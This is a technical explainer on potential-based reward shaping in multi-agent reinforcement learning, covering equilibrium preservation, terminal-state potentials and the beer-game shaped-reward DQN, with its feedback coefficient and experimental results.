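Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any shaping term that is not potential-based can change which policy is best in some environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends this result to several agents with a three-state example. An agent in state 1 can go to the final state 3 directly or through state 2. If state 3 has a potential of zero, a potential-based term adds the same discounted total on both routes. Suppose instead that the agent gets a bonus of 1 for entering state 2, and no later penalty cancels it. If the true reward is ½ for the direct route and zero for the detour, the direct route is better, but the agent prefers the detour because the bonus raises its total to 1. For any other term that is not potential-based, some choice of true rewards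 in a similar environment also makes the agent switch to the worse route.

A designer therefore needs the potential-based form only for a guarantee that holds in every environment. Other terms can be harmless in a particular environment. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a term does no harm if its expected value is the same for every action in every state, but checking this requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each new state.

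### When the episode ends

Most training tasks end after a finite number of steps, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the state with no true reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

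The remedy is to count the potential of the last state as zero, so that the agent gives back everything it has gained from shaping. The rule also applies when training stops after a fixed number of steps, as in the beer game. Without it, giving well-stocked supply chains a high potential would reward firms for beer left over in the last period. A state that ends one game can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

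This rule can give agents a large shaping reward for failing during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Each agent saw only the cells near it. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and both the goal and the lava ended the episode with a potential of 0. Halfway along, a step into the lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying was never optimal, because the shaping rewards had the same discounted total whether the agent died or arrived, and only arriving earned the true reward. But with a potential based on straight-line distance, more than twice as many agents died in the lava early in training.

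That potential also did not clearly speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava did, but in a different maze, where the agents had a narrower view, some runs with it got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. None of the 20 runs with it learned the task. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever was worth about 2, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. So the theorem protects against a real danger, but it guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, not that the learner will find it.

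### Several agents and the choice of equilibrium

With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the question is whether shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does. They hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the telescoping sum to agent i. The value of every policy agent i could adopt changes by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), so its best replies stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

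Grześ reads this proof as assuming one potential for all the agents, whereas Lu and colleagues explicitly give each agent its own. The proof holds either way because it doesn't involve the other agents' rewards. It also doesn't depend on what the agents can see, since the terms cancel along any sequence of states. This matters for the beer game, where each firm sees only its own part of the supply chain.

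However, most interesting games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate this with a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and the payoff is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe branch, both picking a, and both picking b. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe branch.

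Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of independent Q-learners on this game for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. They tested a helpful potential and a misleading one, both of which assigned 5 to the start and 10 to the risky branch. The helpful potential assigned 15 to the state the agents reach by matching, while the misleading one assigned 15 to the state they reach by mismatching. Another set of agents received bonuses that they never had to give back, including 30 for mismatching.

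| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | To match, 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | To take the safe branch |
| Bonuses, not potential-based | To mismatch |

The misleading potential made the agents abandon the risky branch and settle on the safe one after about 10,000 episodes. They did not settle on a mismatch, even though that state had the highest potential. With the bonuses, mismatching gave a reward of −10 + 30 = 20, compared with 10 for matching, so the agents had an incentive to mismatch.

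Wiewiora had earlier shown that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by the potential of each state, which explains why the potential has so much influence on learning. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several agents. A lone Q-learner that explores enough eventually corrects misleading initial estimates, so they only slow its learning. When several agents learn together, each agent's initial estimates affect what all of them experience, and the agents may have settled into a poor equilibrium by the time they correct those estimates.

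Grześ used the same game to show that the rule about final states matters here too. Suppose the game ends when the agents have matched or mismatched, and the designer gives the mismatch state a potential of M. The agents then receive M − 10 for mismatching. With γ = 1, any M above 20 makes this more than they can get by matching, so the shaping creates an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

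### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise the potential as training goes on. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko let the potential depend on time as well as on the state. The shaping terms still cancel as long as the agent, on leaving a state, gives up exactly the potential it received on entering, even if the designer has since changed the function.

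*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to train simulated football teams. A model that compares images with text scores how well a picture of the pitch matches a sentence, for example one describing cooperative attacking play, and this score is the potential. A second model picks new sentences as training proceeds. The teams won more matches and played more as people expect footballers to play. If the equilibria are unchanged, as Ma and colleagues prove, the sentences can only have helped the teams find sensible football, without making it more rewarding than it already was.

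Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 for turning any reward into a potential that depends on the agent's action as well as the state. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. When the potential depends on the action, the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which the agent can influence through its first action. Behboudian and colleagues suggest instead reducing the shaping term to zero by the end of training. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method that scores each agent's contribution to a team and adds the scores as a changing potential, still cites the 2015 conversion as a safe way to include arbitrary rewards.

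How fast a designer can safely change a potential is an open question, even when the potential is valid. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and lists the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

### Why safe shaping cannot rescue the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma starts in one state and ends after a single joint action. Since the final state has a potential of zero, each agent's shaping term is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agents do. If the starting state has a potential of −2, every payoff rises by 2. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 5 for cooperating and 7 for defecting, and against a defector it gets 2 and 3. Defecting still yields 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector.

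If the game is repeated, cooperation can become an equilibrium because the agents can respond to earlier moves. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each, while defecting at once is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is an equilibrium when γ is at least ½. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, but a potential can steer the learners towards the better one. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which an agent with potential-based shaping led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

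The beer-game test case in which only the retailer pays for shortages is more like the one-shot game. When each firm bears only its own costs, the warehouse saves a little by ordering nothing. The best policy for the chain is therefore not an equilibrium, and no choice of potentials can make it one.

*ARMS* (2026) identifies a wider class of reward changes that leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. It proves that, in games where actions have deterministic results, new rewards have this property if they rank every possible course of events in the same order as the old ones. Such changes can't resolve the prisoner's dilemma either, because defection remains the better choice for each player. The proof requires determinism because agents that face chance maximise their average reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 and another gives 0 or 9 with equal probability. The first is better on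 average, but raising the 9 to 20 makes the second better without changing the order of the three outcomes. Partners who choose at random create the same difficulty, so the result is easiest to rely on when nobody randomises.

Making cooperation each agent's best choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma therefore requires a term that changes the equilibria, as Groves transfers and Pigou's toll do. The VCG mechanism also includes a fee that the agent cannot influence, which is more like a potential-based term. In sequential-VCG the two are identical, because the mechanism deducts (1 − γ) times a fixed value from each agent in every period, and potential-based shaping gives the same term when every state has that value as its potential. Sequential-VCG thus combines a transfer that changes what the agents want with a potential-based term that only recovers the organiser's money.

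### Another meaning of potential

"Potential" has a different meaning in game theory, and Garrido-Merchán warns that people regularly confuse the two. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. A shaping potential is a function of the state that the designer is free to choose, whereas a game's potential follows from its payoffs, and many games have none.

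The prisoner's dilemma has one:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 2 | 3 |

Switching to defection raises an agent's payoff by 2 if the other agent cooperates and by 1 if it defects, and the entry in the table rises by the same amount. Agents that keep making changes that benefit themselves therefore move to higher entries until they reach the highest, mutual defection. Potential games are attractive because this step-by-step improvement can't cycle and must end at an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be bad for the group, as it is in this example.

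*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) exploits this property by replacing a game's rewards with those of a similar game that has a potential in a looser sense, where only the direction of each change has to match. Agents then learn quickly, but their average reward can fall, so the paper suggests using the substitute rewards at first and then restoring the originals. Although the method involves a potential, it changes the agents' incentives while it is in use, and the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not apply.

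### When the designer changes the equilibria on purpose

Garrido-Merchán argues that replacing each agent's reward with the sum of all agents' rewards, as in the cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, may be good engineering, but that the designer should report it as a change to the problem. Someone then has to show that the new equilibria are better, since two stag hunters who each receive the group's total reward can still settle on hunting hares.

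When no proof is available, a designer can test the trained agents on the original objective. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, do this in Overcooked, a game in which agents share a kitchen and deliver dishes. A language model writes candidate shaping terms as short programs, and a new team trains from scratch with each one. They then choose between the candidates by the original task reward alone, so large bonuses don't raise a candidate's score. In all four kitchens they tried, the chosen programs led to higher task rewards and more deliveries than the game's default reward. Such a test is weaker than a theorem because another training run or a different kitchen could still lead the agents to a worse equilibrium.

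The feedback in Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues' beer-game agent also changes the incentives. Once a warehouse's reward includes the retailer's shortage costs, ordering nothing is no longer its best policy. Whether the policy it learns instead is good for the whole chain depends on the weight on those costs and on how the other three firms play.

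## How does the shaped-reward deep Q-network for the beer game work?

The designer sets the weight on the other firms' costs with one number, the feedback coefficient β. The shaped-reward DQN (SRDQN) uses β only after each training game, when it corrects the stored costs. The rest of the algorithm is an ordinary DQN adapted to the beer game. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues first posted the paper in 2017, and the journal version appeared in 2022. In their experiments, one firm learns while the other three follow a base-stock policy, the Sterman formula or random orders. These rules are fixed, so the learner's environment stays the same throughout training.

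### What the agent sees and does

In each period the agent observes its stock on hand, its backorders, the quantity it has on order, the latest order from its customer and the latest shipment from its supplier. It does not have the distribution of customer demand, which Clark and Scarf's algorithm requires to compute base-stock levels.

The SRDQN uses the last m periods as its state, because the goods that arrive now depend on an order from at least four periods ago. The window has a fixed length because the full history grows every period and the network needs an input of fixed size. Ideally m would cover all the delays in the chain, which add up to 15 or 16 periods. But a longer window slows training, so Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried 5 and 10, and 10 generally gave lower costs.

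In two studies from 2002 and 2008 that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues review, researchers made the problem easier by letting every agent see all the firms' inventory positions and by sorting each position into one of nine or ten intervals to keep the number of states small. The SRDQN uses only the agent's own numbers and does not group them into intervals.

A firm can order any quantity from zero upwards, but a DQN needs a separate output for every action. The SRDQN therefore uses a "demand plus x" rule, in which the agent orders the quantity d that its customer has just ordered, plus an adjustment x from a short list. In the basic test case, x can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. For larger demands, the list runs from −5 to 5 or from −8 to 8.

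This rule makes good play easy to express, since a firm that has reached its base-stock level chooses x = 0 every time. The rule still allows bad play. For example, if incoming orders never exceed 2, a firm that always chooses x = −2 orders nothing.

The network has 5m inputs, three hidden layers of 180, 130 and 61 units, and one output for each value of x. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs from the layer before and replaces negative results with zero. With m = 10 and five possible adjustments, the network has about 41,000 trainable weights. Each output estimates the total cost from now to the end of the game if the agent chooses that x now and the best adjustments afterwards, so the agent picks the x with the lowest estimate. If that is x = 1 and the customer has just ordered 1, the firm orders 2.

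### Learning from stored games

After every period the program stores the state, the adjustment, the firm's own cost and the next state. It then draws 64 of these experiences at random and adjusts the network to bring its estimate for each one closer to the target

$$y = r + \min_{a} Q^-(s', a)$$

Here r is the stored cost, s′ is the next state and Q⁻ is the target network, which the program updates every 5,000 or 10,000 training steps. The printed algorithm has the current state in place of s′, which is evidently a misprint. In the last period of a game, the target is r.

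This target has no discount factor, so a cost in period 90 counts as much as a cost in period 1. The true Q-value is the sum of all remaining costs, which depends heavily on how many periods are left. But the agent's state does not include the period number, and the simulator draws the length of each game at random. The network can therefore learn only an average over early and late periods, and the agent follows the same policy throughout a game.

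Training begins once the memory contains at least 500 games and continues for up to 60,000 games. The memory holds the latest million experiences, or about the last 10,000 games if training games last 100 periods, as the test games do.

### The correction after each game

With nothing but its own costs in memory, a warehouse that pays nothing for shortages would learn to order nothing. The correction prevents this. When a game ends, the program uses the chain's total cost to change every cost that agent i stored during the game:

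$$r_t^i \leftarrow r_t^i + \frac{\beta_i}{3}\left(\omega - \tau^i\right), \qquad t = 1,\dots,T$$

T is the number of periods, ω is the whole chain's average cost per period, and τ is the agent's own average cost per period. So ω − τ is the average cost per period of the other three firms combined. Dividing by 3 gives the average for one of those firms, and β sets the weight on that average.

Suppose a game lasts four periods, the warehouse pays 4 in total and the other three firms pay 12. Then ω is 4, τ is 1 and the difference is 3. With β = 3, the program adds 3 to each stored cost:

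| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse's own cost | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrected cost | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The correction uses only information that every player has when the game ends. A player who knows the total cost can subtract its own costs to find the others' combined costs. After training, the agent no longer needs the correction and plays from its own observations.

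The program never revises a correction, which makes it a problem to reuse old experiences from the replay memory. A Q-learner can normally reuse them because the cost of a step does not depend on the agent's later actions, but a corrected cost does, since it includes the other firms' costs for the whole game. Early in training, the agent acts at random up to 90% of the time, so a sensible order can get a large correction because of random orders elsewhere in the same game. The problem shrinks as random actions become less frequent. In a full run of 60,000 games, their rate is down to 10% for roughly the last 12,000, so by the end the memory contains only games from that stage.

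### The correction as a Groves transfer

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues call this scheme reward shaping. Adding up the corrected costs over a game shows that it also has a meaning in mechanism design. Let Cᵢ be the agent's own total cost and C₋ᵢ the total cost of the other three firms. Since the program adds the same amount T times, and ω − τ equals C₋ᵢ/T, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t^i + \frac{\beta_i}{3}(\omega-\tau^i)\right] = C_i + \frac{\beta_i}{3}\,C_{-i}$$

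The agent therefore gives the other firms' costs a weight of w = β/3. When β = 3, the weight is 1, and the agent's corrected costs add up to the chain's total cost, like the 16 in the example. The correction is then a Groves transfer in the form of a charge. Setting β = 1 gives the other firms' costs only a third of the weight needed to match the total cost.

The correction is not potential-based, because it adds up to a multiple of the other firms' costs, which depend on what the agent orders. For a single firm that already bears all the relevant costs, potential-based shaping can be better. *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses it to train a DQN that manages perishable goods, guided by ordering rules that already work well. Such guidance can make training more stable, but it would not give a warehouse an incentive to reduce the retailer's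 shortages.

Even a very small β removes the worst incentive in the beer game. Over 100 periods, a warehouse that orders nothing raises the other firms' costs by about 99 per period and saves itself about 0.06. Over a whole game, any β above roughly 0.002 makes ordering nothing leave the warehouse worse off. The exact value of β matters for decisions with closer trade-offs, such as how much spare stock to hold.

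### Why later actions carry less weight

With β = 3, an agent that chose a complete policy before the game and judged it by its total corrected cost would have exactly the chain's objective. A Q-learning agent instead compares the costs still to come each time it acts. In period t there are T − t + 1 periods left, including the current one, and each contains 1/T of the correction for the whole game. If an action changes the other firms' total cost by Δ, the agent's remaining corrected costs change by

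$$\frac{\beta_i}{3}\cdot\frac{T-t+1}{T}\cdot\Delta$$

in addition to any change in its own costs.

In the four-period game, suppose the warehouse could have saved the other firms 2 by ordering differently in period 3. They would have paid 10 instead of 12, which would have lowered the correction from 3 to 2.5 per period. Because only periods 3 and 4 remained, the warehouse's remaining costs would have fallen by 1, half of what the others saved. In a 100-period game with β = 3, a firm's remaining costs include the full effect of its period 1 action on the other firms' costs, half the effect of its period 51 action, and a hundredth of the effect of its period 100 action.

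The loss of weight does little harm in the last few periods, because goods a firm orders then will not arrive before the game ends. It does more harm in the middle of the game, when an order can still prevent many periods of shortages.

The agent cannot see the period number, so it learns one policy from a mixture of periods and cannot switch from reducing the team's costs early on to reducing its own later. Averaged over all periods, the factor is (T + 1)/(2T), or just over one half for a 100-period game. By this calculation, β would have to be about 6 to give the other firms' costs full weight on average.

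Sequential-Groves avoids the problem because its transfers follow the others' rewards period by period. The deep Q-network could do the same by adding the other firms' costs in period t to the agent's stored cost for that period. An action's effects on the other firms would then count toward the agent's costs only from the period of the action onward. These per-period costs are available in a simulator, but a player in the beer game learns only the total.

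A designer who has only the total could add the whole charge to the last period. The undiscounted sum from any earlier period would then include it, so the charge would count in full for every action. But learning would be much harder, because the agent would have to connect a charge at the end of the game with an order up to 99 periods earlier. Spreading the charge evenly gives the agent an earlier but weaker signal.

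### Choosing β

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried β values of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. They found that an agent learns to minimise its own cost instead of the total when β is very small, and that it tries to reduce the other firms' costs and neglects its own when β is very large.

Suppose β is 5 and, ignoring discounting, an agent can make a move that costs it 3 and saves the other firms 2. The move costs the chain a net 1. But the agent multiplies the saving by β/3, which makes it worth about 3.33, so the move looks worthwhile. With β = 3, the saving is worth 2 and the agent rejects the move. The weighted saving equals the agent's cost at β = 4.5. With β = 40, the agent would pay 3 to save the others as little as 0.23.

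Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues chose β by testing how well the trained agents played. After every 100 training games, they ran 50 new games of 100 periods each and measured the chain's total cost without the correction, so a poor β showed up as a higher cost. The search took a lot of computation because β was only one of several settings. They trained 140 networks to find the best ones for the basic case, which took about 329 days of processor time.

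The best value of β depended on the agent's place in the chain. *Online Supplements for A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, published with the journal version, compares settings for an agent whose partners follow base-stock policies. As retailer, the agent did well with β at 20 and best at 40, while smaller values worked better further up the chain. According to the supplement, the retailer needs a larger coefficient because it bears the largest share of the cost.

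Under optimal play in the basic case, the retailer pays about 2.01 per period and the other three firms together pay about 0.09. With β = 40, the correction adds about 1.24 per period to the retailer's cost, which is less than the retailer's own cost. The same coefficient would add about 27 per period for the warehouse, whose own cost is 0.06.

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues compare β to the setting λ in the lasso, a regression method that penalises large coefficients. No general rule gives the best λ, so statisticians find it by testing, and the researchers argue that β must be found the same way. But if the correction is read as a Groves transfer, β should be 3 for every firm, however the costs are divided. A unit of cost matters equally to the chain whichever firm pays it, so the agent's objective is the same as the chain's when the weight is 1, which corresponds to a β of 3. The division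 of costs can still affect how easily the network learns.

The harm from an excessive β also depends on how costs are divided among the firms. The other firms already pay almost nothing, so a retailer can save them very little, and weighting their costs heavily gives it little reason to neglect its own customers. A warehouse with the same β has a strong reason to hold far too much stock, because the retailer's shortages are the chain's main expense. This may explain part of the difference between the roles.

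A small change to the formula would remove the danger of excessive weight. Oroojlooy (2021), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and its Application in Supply Chain*, presents the correction in a more general form, as β times some function of the chain's total cost. Suppose that function is simply the average cost per period, ω, with the agent's own share left in. The corrected costs then add up to

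$$(1+\beta)\,C_i + \beta\,C_{-i}$$

The weight on the others relative to the agent itself is β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. This is the same as adding α times the group's payoff, as Apt and Schäfer do. A large β would bring the weight close to 1 and make up for most of the weight that later actions lose. The SRDQN formula subtracts the agent's own cost first, so its weight reaches 1 at β = 3 and exceeds 1 at higher values.

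### Why values above 3 may have trained better

The lowest value Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried was 5, so their experiments do not show that 20 or 40 is better than 3. The way the network learns gives some reasons to expect that a value above 3 would do better, but these are inferences from the algorithm that the researchers did not test.

The loss of weight over time already raises the appropriate β to about 6, and learning one step at a time probably raises it further. The target for an action in period t includes that period's corrected cost, which contains only 1/T of the action's effect on the other firms. The rest must come from the network's estimate for the next state, which averages over all the games that passed through similar states.

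In each period that the agent's state still shows signs of the action, such as goods on order, that average can include another 1/T of the effect. If the state looks the same whatever the agent did once the goods have arrived and the window of m periods has moved on, the estimate no longer includes anything specific to the action, even though the corrections in all the remaining periods do. If the signs last for L periods, the action's effect on the others gets a weight of about (β/3) × (L/T).

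With a window of 10 periods and a delivery time of at least 4, L might be around 15. For a 100-period game, the three ways of calculating the weight give these results:

| β | Weight over the whole game | Average weight over the remaining periods | Weight if signs last 15 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
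| 100 | 33.3 | 16.8 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 33.7 | 10.0 |

In the last column, the other firms' costs get their proper weight at β = 20, within the range that worked well for the retailer. The agreement is only rough, since L is a guess and must vary between actions.

Noise may matter too. With β = 3, an action that saves the other firms 2 over a 100-period game lowers the correction by only 0.02 per period, while the agent's own cost in the basic case changes in steps of 2. A larger β makes the effect on the other firms easier to detect against the fluctuations in the agent's own costs, but it also magnifies the fluctuations in the correction caused by random demand. Beyond some point, these fluctuations hide the agent's own costs, which may be another reason very large values fail.

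An excessive weight may also do little harm because firms order whole units. Suppose each extra unit of spare stock costs the warehouse 2, and the first four units save the other firms 6, 2.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The chain does best with two units, since the third costs more than it saves. The warehouse will keep two at any weight between 0.8 and about 2.2, which corresponds to a β between 2.4 and about 6.7. At β = 40 it would keep all four, and the chain would gain 1.6 instead of 4.5. A selfish warehouse would keep none, and the chain would gain nothing.

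Later researchers, including Rozhkov, Alyamovskaya and Zakhodiakin (2025) in *The beer game bullwhip effect mitigation*, have also shaped rewards for this kind of supply chain. Varying the length of the game and the agent's window could test the explanation based on lost weight. If it is right, the best β should rise with the number of periods and fall as m grows. The best β should also move towards 3 if the program added the other firms' actual costs to each period instead of an average over the game.

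## How well did the shaped-reward network play the beer game?

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tested the SRDQN in each of the four roles, with partners that followed a base-stock policy, the Sterman formula or a rule that adds a random adjustment to each incoming order. After training, they measured the whole chain's average cost over 50 new games, then replaced the network with a base-stock player and compared the costs. The figures below come from the preprint, and the journal version added tests on real-world data.

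### Base-stock partners

When its partners follow the optimal base-stock policy, the network's best reply is to follow it too, so it can at best match the benchmark. In the basic test case, a chain of four base-stock players cost 2.07 per period. Replacing one of them with the SRDQN raised the cost by 2.31% on average, which is close for a player that does not know the demand distribution.

Costs were high early in training and settled after about 25,000 games. In one sample game with the network as retailer, the chain's cost was 1.54 per period, compared with 1.49 for the benchmark. The network's stock and orders moved much like a base-stock player's, although it did not order up to a strictly fixed level.

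The 2.31% is probably a little flattering, because it describes the β and other settings that did best in test games.

They then tried three harder demand patterns from earlier studies:

| Pattern | Customer demand per period | Shortage cost per unit | Holding cost per unit | Adjustments x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 8, all equally likely | 1 at every firm | 0.5 at every firm | −8 to 8 |
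| Normal | About 10, standard deviation 2 | 10 at the retailer, 0 elsewhere | 1 at the retailer, falling to 0.25 at the manufacturer | −5 to 5 |
| Classic | 4 for four periods, then 8 | 1 at every firm | 0.5 at every firm | −8 to 8 |

The network has to choose between 11 or 17 adjustments here instead of 5. It must also place its order before it sees the shipment arriving in that period. With base-stock partners, the chain's cost exceeded the benchmark by these percentages:

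| Network's role | Uniform | Normal | Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 13.22 | 5.19 | 45.86 |
| Warehouse | 20.18 | 11.28 | 36.92 |
| Distributor | 13.05 | 5.04 | 96.36 |
| Manufacturer | 3.87 | 1.69 | −13.13 |
| Average | 12.58 | 5.80 | 41.50 |

The percentage gaps in the classic case look large because the benchmark cost is almost zero. Once demand has settled at 8, the base-stock levels leave every firm with no stock or backorders, so the only costs come from the adjustment at the start. The benchmark averages 0.34 and the network's chain 0.49, a difference of 0.15. Longer games shrink the difference but not the percentage. In a 500-period game with the network as retailer, its chain still cost about 45% more than the benchmark (0.0090 against 0.0062).

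The network could beat the benchmark as manufacturer because the levels used in the classic game are optimal for a constant demand of 8, but demand starts at 4. The uniform benchmark is also approximate, because Clark and Scarf's algorithm does not cover shortage costs at every firm and the researchers had to estimate the levels by another method.

### Partners who over-react

The Sterman formula makes for much worse partners. In the basic case, four formula players cost the chain 45.13 per period, about 22 times the benchmark. With no known best reply as a yardstick, the researchers compared the network with a base-stock player in the same role. The last two columns divide the network's saving between the firm it controls and the other three:

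| Role | Chain's cost with a base-stock player | Chain's cost with the SRDQN | Saving at that firm | Saving at the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Warehouse | 33.27 | 25.72 | 0.13 | 7.42 |
| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 | 0.14 | 14.65 |
| Manufacturer | 31.52 | 6.64 | 0.07 | 24.81 |

The network did best as manufacturer, where it cut the chain's cost by 79% compared with a base-stock player. Almost all of that saving went to the other three firms, which the network did not control. The manufacturer pays 12.60 per period when all four firms use the formula, 0.07 when it uses a base-stock policy and nothing when the network plays its role. The other three firms together pay 32.53 when everyone uses the formula, 31.45 with a base-stock manufacturer and 6.64 with the network.

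The partners' costs suggest how this happened. In the basic case, the warehouse and the distributor pay only for holding stock, at 2 per unit, so dividing each firm's cost by 2 gives its average stock. With a base-stock manufacturer, the warehouse held about 5.3 units and the distributor about 5.1, although the formula's target is 1. With the network as manufacturer, they held about 0.9 and 0.1.

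A base-stock manufacturer orders exactly what the distributor ordered, so it eventually fills every oversized order in full. The network can order less than the distributor asked for and let the backlog grow at no cost to the manufacturer. *Online Supplements for A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* confirms that the network learned to exploit the fact that only the retailer is charged for shortages. The retailer's cost also fell, from 10.72 to 4.68, so the network did not save money by depriving the rest of the chain of stock.

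Almost all the benefit went to firms further down the chain than the network. When the network played the warehouse, it cut the retailer's cost from 9.99 to 1.74, but the distributor and the manufacturer had slightly higher costs than with a base-stock warehouse. A firm decides how much it sends down the chain but influences the firms above it only through its orders, and formula players over-react even to steady orders. The manufacturer has three firms below it and the retailer has none, which fits the order of the results.

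The comparison is somewhat unfair to the base-stock player. It kept the levels that are best when all four firms follow base-stock policies (8 for the retailer and the warehouse, 0 for the distributor and the manufacturer), whereas the network had trained with these particular partners. A manufacturer with a level below zero would carry a permanent backlog, which the distributor would count as goods on order, so the distributor would order less. A base-stock player with a better level might therefore have achieved some of the network's gain, but the preprint does not include that test.

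### Harder demand and random partners

With harder demand, the network again beat the base-stock player in every role when the partners used the Sterman formula. With random partners the results were mixed. The table shows the percentage change in the chain's cost when the network replaced the base-stock player, so negative numbers favour the network:

| Network's role | Sterman, uniform | Sterman, normal | Sterman, classic | Random, uniform | Random, normal | Random, classic |
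|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | −23 | −6 | −71 | +11 | −54 | −23 |
| Warehouse | −38 | −29 | −65 | +3 | −22 | −2 |
| Distributor | −24 | −39 | −81 | +7 | −10 | −3 |
| Manufacturer | −11 | −10 | −21 | +3 | −7 | 0 |
| Average | −24 | −21 | −60 | +6 | −23 | −7 |

The 79% saving in the manufacturer's role was unusual. With these demand patterns and partners that ordered by formula, the manufacturer was one of the roles where the network helped least. The absence of a cost for upstream shortages cannot fully explain the 79% saving, because those shortages were also free under normal demand, where the saving was only 10%.

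The largest savings came with classic demand, where nothing is random. Customers order the same quantities in every game and the partners respond by a fixed formula, so the network was tested in a situation it had already practised for tens of thousands of games. This is a fair test of whether it can learn to respond well to known partners, but it gives little evidence of how the network would handle unexpected situations.

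With random partners and uniform demand, the network did worse than the base-stock player in all four roles. This contradicts Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues' conclusion that the network does well however the other firms play and whatever the demand, although its average cost over the three demand patterns was still 8% lower than the base-stock player's.

The size of the random adjustments may explain the losses. Under uniform demand, a random partner can change an order by up to 8 units in either direction, but customers order only 4 on average. The orders that reach the firms upstream therefore carry little information about customer demand, which leaves the network little to learn. The classic game used the same adjustments, and the network's advantage there was 3% or less in every role except the retailer's. Under normal demand, where the adjustments were at most 5 units and demand averaged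 10, the network won clearly.

The tests on real-world data gave similar results. They covered six product categories from two data sets, with the network in each of the four roles. With base-stock partners, the benchmark had lower costs by a statistically significant margin in 12 of the 24 cases, and the supplement reports no significant difference in the other 12. With formula partners, the network beat the base-stock player in most cases.

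Training from scratch for every role and setting is slow, so the researchers also tried transfer learning, in which a new network starts with the weights of a trained one and keeps its first layers fixed. This cut processor time about 17-fold, mainly because it took 12 training runs instead of 140. With base-stock partners, the transferred networks' costs were 6% to 17% above the benchmark.

### How much did the shaping contribute?

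The tests compare a trained network with a base-stock player. Measuring the effect of the shaping would require training the same network on its own costs alone, with β set to zero, and the researchers report no such run. The supplement varies β only with base-stock partners, so it does not show how much the coefficient matters with the over-reacting partners that made the network look best. The supplement's argument against an ordinary DQN relies on the thought experiment in which the upstream firms order nothing.

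Even so, the manufacturer's result in the basic case would be hard to explain without the shaping. A base-stock manufacturer already paid only 0.07, so a network trained only on its own costs could have saved at most 0.07. That training would not have favored the policy that saved the other firms 24.81 over one that ordered nothing, but the shaped reward did because it included feedback from the other firms' costs.

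The evidence is much weaker for the retailer. In the same set of tests, the network saved 1.38 as retailer, but 1.00 of that came from its own cost, so an unshaped network might have done nearly as well. Under uniform and classic demand, every firm pays for its own shortages, so each has its own reason to keep goods moving. The network's savings there could come mostly from a DQN's ability to adapt to its partners, with or without shaping.

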